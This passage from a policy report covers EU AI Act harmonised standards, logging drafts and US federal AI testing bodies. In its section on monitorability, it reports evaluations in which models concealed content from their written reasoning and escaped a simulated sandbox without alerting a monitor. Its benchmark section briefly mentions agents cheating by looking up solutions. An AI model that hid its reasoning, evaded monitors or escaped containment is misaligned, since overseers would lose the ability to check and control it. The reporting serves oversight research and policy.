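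JTC 21 also had to write a new text on quality management, because the Commission ruled that the obvious candidate, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable. International AI standards tend to deal with risks to the organisation's own objectives, while the Act deals with risks to people. A bank using AI to assess loans might count bad debts as a risk in the first sense. Wrongly turning down an applicant is a risk in the second sense, even if the bank loses nothing. This difference is a fair reason to depart from an international standard, and world trade rules allow for it.

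In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures aimed at having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still see each draft for final comments. The boards also decided that a draft with a positive result at public enquiry could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would then address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, after publishing the current one.

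The last of these measures has the most serious drawback. If a consumer group finds a real flaw during the enquiry and the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the flaw stays in a document that shifts the burden of proof in companies' favour. The Commission also promised to check each requested standard before its enquiry. This should catch legal defects sooner, but outsiders will be commenting on a text that officials have already examined and that the committee does not intend to change soon. CEN and CENELEC call the package exceptional and temporary, and say they consulted the main civil society organisations about it. They had a reasonable case for speed, because the legal obligations were then less than a year away and providers had no standards to follow.

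### The first standard, EN 18286

EN 18286:2026 was the first standard to complete the process. It covers quality management systems, the procedures companies use to make sure their products meet requirements. The draft that went to enquiry defines quality as compliance with all the duties the Act places on providers. A company following the draft has to work out which rules apply to its AI system, assign responsibility for meeting them, and keep records of design and testing. The company must also supervise its suppliers, monitor the AI system after sale and report serious incidents.

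The public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June, while Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, gives 12 July as the adoption date. CEN and CENELEC announced publication on 30 July. The standard may not have used the October shortcut, because its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June. But the entry lists the same start and end date for that stage, so it could have been an administrative step rather than a real ballot.

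There is good evidence that the Official Journal has cited EN 18286, although online trackers disagree. Digital Policy Alert identifies the legal act as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and says the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on a Spanish engineers' website, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The catalogue entry marks the standard "Not Harmonized", but its status information dates from June, before the citation.

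The presumption of conformity that comes with EN 18286 covers only Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A company can follow the standard and still have no agreed method for showing that its software is accurate or that a human can oversee it properly. The draft also has an annex on consulting affected people about their fundamental rights, but the annex is "informative", meaning that compliance with it is optional.

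The standards that deal more directly with the AI systems themselves were still unfinished in the summer of 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's quality portal, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, datasets, bias, cybersecurity, conformity assessment and the evaluation of computer vision systems. JTC 21 had published 18 documents by then and was preparing 35 more, but many of these are technical reports or other texts that the Commission did not request as harmonised standards.

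### The new deadlines

The obligations for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 8 July the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The preamble to the amendments, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), says that the "delayed preparation of standards" and late arrangements for national supervision made compliance more burdensome than expected.

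Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the obligations now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, for systems in the areas listed in the Act's third annex, such as employment, education and law enforcement. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

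In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply after harmonised standards or other support tools became available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Late standards were a reason for the postponement, but the adopted amendments keep only the final dates, which apply whether or not the standards are ready.

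Fixed dates are probably the better choice, although they rule out an earlier start if the standards are ready sooner. Under the Commission's proposal, a company that disliked the Act could have delayed its obligations until the final date by raising objections in JTC 21, and honest objections would have been hard to distinguish from tactical ones. With fixed dates, a company gains no time by delaying a standard. Under either plan, JTC 21 could still miss the final date. Small providers would then face the full obligations with little guidance, and the EU would face pressure to postpone again. Because it has already postponed once, it may struggle to convince companies that the next deadline is firm.

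### Why a code of practice covers frontier models

None of these standards deals directly with the duties of companies that develop frontier models. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", a category that depends partly on training compute. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC leaves those rules out. A harmonised standard would apply to a recruitment tool built on a large language model, but not to the model developer's duty to assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

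The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, before JTC 21 had finished its first standard. Methods for testing frontier models were also changing too fast for a committee that takes years to reach agreement. The Act therefore allows developers to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in under a year, taking comments from companies, academics and civil society, and published it in July 2025.

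The European Commission has endorsed the Code, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. But the Code does not carry the presumption of conformity, which the Commission says is unique to harmonised standards. National standards bodies did not vote on the Code, and each developer decides whether to sign it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. Developers that do not sign are still subject to the Act and must show compliance by other means.

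The Code is also less exact than a standard should be. Its Commitment 8 requires developers to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. Developers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of this one commitment. It examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and supplies a checklist that a good technical standard would have included from the start.

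Some of this vagueness is useful. A developer can meet the commitment in a way that suits its own organisation, and experts can revise a code faster than a standard. But two developers can follow the Code while doing quite different things, so a regulator has more trouble comparing them. Vagueness also gives the Commission more power than it has over high-risk systems, because its AI Office both supervised the drafting and enforces the rules.

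### Who writes the rules

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's handling of the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see whom the experts represented. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

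Figures on who employs JTC 21's experts are disputed. The Commission says it has no official statistics, and JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The best available number comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, which would leave industry with less than half.

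That figure does not settle the argument, because it comes from a voluntary survey and an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients. The complainant wants consultants to disclose such clients. A headcount also gives the same weight to an engineer whose employer pays for two days of committee work a week and a volunteer who reads the drafts at night. Much of the work is writing text and answering hundreds of comments, so the time participants spend probably matters more than how many there are.

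Civil society has better access to JTC 21 than to most standards work. EU law recognises four European organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, and all four follow the committee. The small business organisation, SBS, leads the working group that produced EN 18286 and is responsible for the risk management draft. The trade union organisation, ETUC, has led the inclusiveness group since 2023, and the consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group. None of the four can vote, because only national bodies have votes.

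The EU also pays for their participation. The Commission gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS (the environmental organisation) and €366,000 to ETUC. SBS has received €1.65 million in grants. These sums cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery.

The Commission's main defence is that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise. Companies are also the main users of the standards. The complainant had proposed applying to the committee the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of much of the knowledge it needs.

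This is a good argument against excluding companies, and the shortage of experts in JTC 21 supports it. It is a weaker argument against disclosure, because engineers don't lose their expertise by naming their employers. When participants use information from meetings, CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct bars them from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. This rule may help people speak more frankly, but outsiders cannot tell whether a clause came from a university or from a company that would profit from it.

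### Two court rulings

The argument for openness rests partly on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose when an Irish builder sued the supplier of stone that had damaged a building. The Court held that a harmonised standard, though written by a private body, forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, so the Court can interpret it. The judges relied in part on the Commission's close control over the drafting process. The Commission has since tightened its procedures, and it now cites standards in the section of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

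In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because standards bodies hold copyright in these documents and sell them. The Court ruled against the Commission because people's right to know the law created an overriding public interest in disclosure. A company or citizen should therefore be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission without buying it. Free access helps small firms but threatens the sales income that standards bodies use to pay for their work.

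Corporate Europe Observatory argues that if standards are law, their drafting should be as open as lawmaking. The Commission answers that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling on access does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It adds that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission is probably right about the ruling's scope, since both cases concerned standards that had already been cited. But access after citation comes too late for anyone who wants to change the text. The public enquiry comes earlier, though under the October 2025 measures comments may be deferred to the next edition.

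The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which decided the complaint on 25 November 2026, found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made non-binding suggestions for doing so. The Commission has some leverage over these bodies because it funds part of their work and can attach reporting duties to its requests.

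## Standards for what AI systems must log

EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. When an AI system harms someone, an investigator needs more specific evidence. This is usually a log, a time-stamped record the system made automatically while it ran. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to produce logs but hardly describes them, so most of the detail depends on two standards that were still drafts in mid-2026.

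### What the Act requires

High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online edition of the Act. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the logs should help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor its product after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor how it runs.

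The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German association of electrical engineers, lists the minimum records: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires only a level of traceability "appropriate" to the system's purpose and does not mention file formats, clocks or identifiers. A bank could therefore argue that it complies whether it logs three short lines for each loan application or saves a full transcript.

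Article 19, as published by activemind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP.

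### How the two drafts fit together

The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers logging in any AI system anywhere. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects logging to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this division to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO normally leads on the technical work and CEN adopts the result or builds on it. Only the European draft has the annex that can lead to a presumption of conformity.

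CEN's European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, makes parts of ISO/IEC 24970 binding on anyone who follows it. Countries outside the EU therefore have some say in how companies comply with EU law. ANSI, the American standards body, runs the secretariat of SC 42, which wrote the international draft, and China is a voting member. The EU keeps control of the last step, because JTC 21 can add to the international text and the Commission can refuse to cite the resulting standard.

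JTC 21's European draft makes at least one important addition to the international draft by defining harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. This settles whose risk counts, which the international draft leaves open even though it makes risk the main reason for logging an event. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because of a similar problem.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The table compares the European draft with the version of ISO/IEC 24970 that CEN put to its members in November 2025. SC 42 may have changed some of the international text since then.

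| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The provider selects them by risk. Triggers include errors, user requests, suspected attacks, model drift and human intervention. | The provider selects them for each purpose in Article 12 and keeps reassessing the choice. |
| Fields | No fixed format. Error details, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. | Refers to ISO/IEC 24970, with extra records for remote biometric identification. |
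| Time stamps | Recommended. Their accuracy must suit the event. | Periods of use, for remote biometric identification. |
| Integrity | The provider must identify what protection the logs need. | A separate clause on protecting logs. |
| Retention | Long-term storage only for logs that law or regulation requires. | Longer if the harm is irreversible. |
| Access | The provider's rules decide who can read, write or delete. Outsiders need permission and must store the logs securely. | Logs must let deployers monitor the system. |

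The international draft's requirements for time stamps are surprisingly weak. Under its clause on traceability, log entries only "should" have a time stamp, although VDE's summary of a later clause lists time stamps among what logs must record. The draft also recommends ISO 8601-1, a standard way of writing dates and times, and addresses time stamps that lack a time zone. This would have helped the investigator in the case of the wrongly ordered chemical, who had one log in local time and another in universal time.

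The European draft has a more demanding definition of an event, which includes an expected change that fails to happen, such as an alarm that stays silent. But it defines traceability more narrowly than the word suggests. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A system can meet this requirement without recording why it rejected a particular person.

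Both texts are late for companies that need to build logging into their products. ISO/IEC registered its project in March 2024. Smith reports that the text had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, and according to Portail Qualité the standard was still under development in July. The European draft went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date in its catalogue entry. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the entry for the same draft from the Serbian standards body ISS, gives 27 July as the closing date.

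The catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the projected publication date for the European logging standard. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about eleven weeks after publication. At the same pace, the logging standard would gain legal effect in mid-August 2027, leaving providers less than four months before the first high-risk obligations start on 2 December. The draft also depends on JTC 21's unfinished risk management standard, so a delay to that text could delay the logging standard too.

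### A loan application, entry by entry

The Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of €12,000, to be repaid at €260 a month. The bank's AI agent, a program that can choose and carry out steps by itself, first queries a credit register. It sends her name but leaves out her date of birth, and the register returns a record of someone else's default. The agent then calls an affordability calculator, which shows she has €310 a month to spare. The agent recommends refusal because of the default. A clerk notices the mix-up, overrides the agent and approves the loan.

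The loan file shows an ordinary approval, but the agent could make the same mistake with the next applicant, and a clerk in more of a hurry might miss it. An investigator would want the entries below. The right-hand column applies the international draft unless it names the European one.

| Time (UTC) | Log entry | Do the drafts require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Application 4471 arrives with the applicant's details. | Yes, if relevant to risk, as an input. |
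| 10:02:11 | Versions of the model, software and instructions in use. | In effect yes, under the European draft's definition of traceability. |
| 10:02:13 | Agent queries the credit register by name only. | Probably, if relevant to risk, because part of the system caused the event. |
| 10:02:14 | Register returns record 88310, a default. | Probably, if relevant to risk. The draft names external data as a possible source. |
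| 10:02:16 | Calculator receives income and debts and returns €310. | Probably, if relevant to risk. |
| 10:02:19 | Agent recommends refusal and gives the default as its reason. | The recommendation, yes, if relevant to risk. The reason is optional. |
| 10:09:40 | Clerk 27 changes the result to approval. | Yes, if relevant to risk, as a human intervention. The clerk's identity only where privacy permits. |
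| 10:09:40 | Clerk notes that the default belongs to another person. | Optional. |
| Every entry | A shared case number. | Some way of linking entries, if necessary for managing risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. |
| Every entry | The time itself. | Recommended. |

In nearly every case, whether the log holds what an investigator needs depends on the provider's own view of the risks. A provider that had foreseen cases of mistaken identity would log the register query in full. One that hadn't might save only the recommendation and the override, and the investigator could not tell whether the error was in the agent's query or the register's response. The international draft requires providers to explain and justify, in their technical documentation, how they chose which events to log, so an authority can challenge a poor choice, though perhaps only after something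 has gone wrong.

There is a decent case for this flexibility, because the same standard has to cover loan software and medical devices and, according to the international draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. Still, a short compulsory core would add little work and suit almost any system: the time and time zone, the software version, a case number, and any human override.

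Providers make a similar judgement about how long to keep logs. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the European draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A provider might say that refusing a loan is reversible, since the applicant can apply again, and delete the logs after the six-month minimum, but a pattern of unfair refusals could take years to become visible. Financial services law may well require banks to keep the logs longer, but employers using recruitment software have no such rule.

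### Reasoning that leaves no trace

The agent's stated reason is the weakest evidence in the loan log. An investigator can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but the model may also have relied on something it did not write down.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studies monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how far people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and investigating AI might become harder. By December, test results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) showed that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable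 were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

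OpenAI researchers expect written reasoning to become a weaker guide to how a model reaches its answers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) links better base models to stronger reasoning without written steps, and some later training to greater control over what a model writes. Screening a loan application is much easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model could probably do it without writing out its reasoning. A rule that providers must save the reasoning text would therefore not guarantee an explanation.

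Logs can partly make up for this if they preserve enough to repeat the decision. Suppose an investigator suspects that the loan agent penalises applicants from a certain district. With the original inputs, the tools' outputs, the model version and its settings, the investigator could run the case 100 times unchanged and 100 times with only the address changed. If the agent recommends refusal 60 times for one address and 20 times for the other, the address affects its recommendation, regardless of the reasons it wrote down. This test works only if the provider still has the old model. The European draft's definition of traceability does not require that anyone be able to rerun a decision.

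Records of actions are firmer evidence, but a reader can misunderstand them. AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor missed these escapes even though it had the record of actions, but it caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

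### Many agents, private data and storage

Agents from several companies can cause harm together while each one's log looks normal. For example, three lenders' agents might each approve a €5,000 loan to the same man within a minute, when he can afford any one of the loans but not all three. Each log shows a sensible decision, and the problem appears only when someone combines the logs. Combining them requires synchronized clocks, a common way to identify the borrower, and three companies willing to share their records.

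The international draft recognises that a system's logs may include information from other AI systems, such as a decision one system passes to another. But it places duties on the organisation responsible for each system, and it does not create an identifier that companies must share.

A shared identifier would also make it easier to track people, so the problem is partly about privacy. The loan log contains a woman's debts, a stranger's default and a clerk's working habits. Deleting the names protects all three people, but the bank may then be unable to find the right entries when the woman complains. A common compromise is to replace each name with a code and store the key separately, with stricter access. The international draft allows less logging for privacy reasons if the technical documentation justifies it.

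A full log could also reveal company secrets, such as the instructions a developer gives its model or the way a bank weighs applicants. According to VDE's summary, the access rules let third parties see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and deletion. These conditions are reasonable for a business partner but may obstruct an outside investigator, unless a law or a court grants access.

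Storing text logs is less of a problem than companies might suggest. If the bank handles 2,000 applications a day and writes ten one-kilobyte entries for each, the logs take up less than 4 gigabytes after six months. Saving a megabyte of full text per application takes about 366 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Video takes far more space. A single camera recording at four megabits per second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, or nearly 8 terabytes in six months, and a city may have thousands of cameras. The international draft therefore lets providers vary how often they record, such as by logging more during a cyberattack, but requires them to document what the system does when its log memory is full.

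### The formats industry already uses

Many software companies have not waited for the committees and already use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides a common way of recording what programs do. It records each operation as a "span" with a start and an end, and links related spans into a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets standard names for the details of AI operations, so that one company's tools can read another's records.

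These conventions are far more specific than either draft standard. They define fields for the model, the agent's version, the conversation and the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model reads and writes, and specify which are compulsory. They also define running a tool as a separate, named operation. In the loan case, the bank would get a structured record of the agent's two tool calls without inventing a format.

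The record would have serious gaps, because engineers designed it mainly for finding faults and tracking costs. The content of messages is "opt-in", so the applicant's details and the agent's wording would be missing unless the bank chose to save them. The predefined operations don't include a clerk's override, though the bank could add one. The conventions also allow sampling, which means keeping only some records to save money. An engineer can find a slow server from one trace in a hundred, but sampling could discard the trace an applicant needs for her complaint.

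OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are also unstable. Greptime (2026), a database company's blog, lists changes between versions and reports finding no public date for a stable one. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository so that they could develop at their own pace. Two months later, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that the new repository had no official release and still labelled the conventions "Development".

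For now, a government-backed standard is unlikely to adopt OpenTelemetry's field names. Formal standards usually change slowly, so a European standard that cited a particular version could tie companies to obsolete names for years. Replacing OpenTelemetry's conventions with an official format would be worse, because companies would have to maintain two sets of records. The committees have shown no sign of wanting one. VDE notes that the international draft imposes no fixed schema, and the data model in its annex is only an example.

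The drafts will probably settle roughly what companies record, while OpenTelemetry or the big software vendors settle how they write it down. This division is sensible if someone makes sure that the industry format can record what the law requires. JTC 21 could publish a short table that matches the legal requirements to OpenTelemetry's fields, and update it more often than the standard itself. SC 42 is also working on ISO/IEC 25870, a list of data elements for reporting AI incidents, which could supply some of the missing fields. Authorities could go further by releasing free software that reads logs in one open format and checks them for gaps. Companies would then have a practical reason to use that format, and it would probably gain a field for human overrides.

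## The United States: a federal centre for voluntary standards and testing

In the United States, industry has traditionally written technical standards, and the government has supplied much of the measurement science behind them. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 put the federal preference for private standards into law, and an agency that uses its own standards instead has to explain why to the White House budget office. The European Union, by contrast, starts from a law and commissions standards to fill in the details.

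NIST, part of the Commerce Department, has no vote in ISO or IEC, so its influence depends on having a good method ready when a committee needs one. For AI, it is also trying out "zero drafts", in which its staff write the first version of a standard, take public comments and then hand the text to a standards body. In a March update to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed outlines for two of them, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models. A committee can rewrite a zero draft, but whoever supplies the first text has a good chance of settling the standard's structure and definitions.

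### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute, a centre inside NIST for testing advanced AI, in November 2023. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

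The original institute described its mission as advancing the science of AI safety. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page now lists serving as industry's main point of contact in government as the first task. CAISSI also makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It examines foreign systems for backdoors. Its international tasks are to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

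CAISI's day-to-day testing seems to have changed less than its goals. In March 2026 it still had early access to frontier models under its agreements, and the companies waived their terms of service so that its staff could try to break the models' safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. CAISI also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and chaired a taskforce on national security testing whose members included the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service.

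The word "dominance" fits a wider policy. George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), a copy of a July 2025 order, includes the aim of having American AI standards "adopted worldwide". Announcing this aim is awkward because a modest coalition of other SC 42 members can block a draft. Every large country would like others to adopt its methods, and writing a good zero draft is a reasonable way to pursue that. However, CAISI is also supposed to defend American companies against foreign rules, and it publishes comparisons in which Chinese models appear much easier to attack. The comparisons may well be accurate, but a committee member from Brazil or India would still have grounds to ask for a second laboratory's results before accepting the test as a standard.

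CAISI is also politically fragile. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that some of the centre's functions are not set out in statute, so the next Commerce Secretary could change them as easily as Lutnick did.

### How to run a benchmark: NIST AI 800-2

The centre's main contribution to evaluation standards so far is NIST AI 800-2, a guideline on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs the test and scores the answers. CAISI released it as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Nobody has to follow it, and no standards body has adopted it.

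The draft divides the work into three stages. The evaluator first decides what the evaluation is for and chooses a benchmark that measures it. A test of general programming knowledge, for example, is a poor measure of whether a model can break into a network. Next, the evaluator decides how to run the test, including the model's instructions, tools and number of attempts, and checks the results for faults, such as an agent cheating by finding the solution online. CAISI has published research on this kind of cheating. Finally, the evaluator analyses the scores, reports them with their statistical uncertainty and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, and draws only the conclusions that the test supports.

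Uncertainty matters most when a score is close to a threshold. Suppose a regulator treats a model as dangerous if it can solve 65% of a certain type of hacking task, and a model solves 120 out of 200, or 60%. The 200 tasks are only a sample, and a different 200 would have given a somewhat different score. If the tasks are independent, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 53% to 67%, so the result does not rule out a true success rate of 65%. A model with that true rate would score 60% or lower about 8% of the time. The evaluator would need about 370 tasks for a score of 60% to rule out 65% at the same level of confidence.

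Real benchmarks often carry less information than the same number of independent tasks would. If the 200 tasks were 40 groups of five near-copies, and the model always solved all five or none, the standard error would be that of 40 tasks, 7.7 points. Running every task ten times shows how reliably the model handles these 200 tasks, but it doesn't solve this problem. An evaluator who treated the 2,000 results as independent would report a standard error of 1.1 points, which is far too small.

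A reporting standard cannot settle how to treat a model whose interval includes the 65% threshold. A cautious regulator could treat the model as dangerous, and a permissive one could treat it as safe. The choice depends on which mistake would be worse, so it should be made by whoever sets the threshold, and NIST AI 800-2 can make sure they know they have to make it.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

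For the most capable models, Trump has given that choice to the NSA. By spring 2026, frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws very quickly, and the White House drafted an order on reviewing such models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, write that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had called that morning to relay the industry's worry that a voluntary review would become a licensing system.

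On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process is to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This early access is meant to let partners such as power grid operators and banks find and fix their weaknesses before the public gets the model.

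The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The NSA's director decides what counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting CISA and White House officials. NIST appears only among the bodies to consult on the programme as a whole, and the order does not mention CAISI. Even that role was an improvement on the May draft, which left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. There is still a reasonable case for the NSA, because it knows how skilled attackers work and its staff can handle classified information about real vulnerabilities.

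The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with cutting this to 30 days and with fending off officials who wanted to make the review mandatory. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that 90 days is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race, and cite a three-month period in which companies released six models. They still thought the May draft worth signing because, without a settled process, the government would get access through back channels on terms that change from case to case.

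### What the government has done since

The government restricted two releases before the framework existed. Within two weeks of the order, it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called "chaotic". On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

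The same day, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. One of them, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo. CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so any ban was either partial or temporary. It may have applied only to American models, but Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to frontier models in general.

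The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed the final text to a larger group of companies at a meeting on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so some of the companies expected to follow it have to rely on their memory of the text.

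Most of what is known about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model is a closed one (its developer does not release the weights for download) with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. The text does not clearly define these capabilities or risks. During the 30 days, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release.

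Leaving out open models is a strange choice if the concern is hacking, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The administration may have judged that a voluntary review would handicap American developers without reaching Chinese ones. But when an open and a closed model are equally able to attack a power grid, the framework excludes the open one, which is harder to control.

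The NSA wants more access to models than the framework requires anyone to give. In August its deputy director said the agency was seeking access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). On 3 September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A separate order, which would have set up an industry-funded regulator, has stalled.

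### When the test is secret

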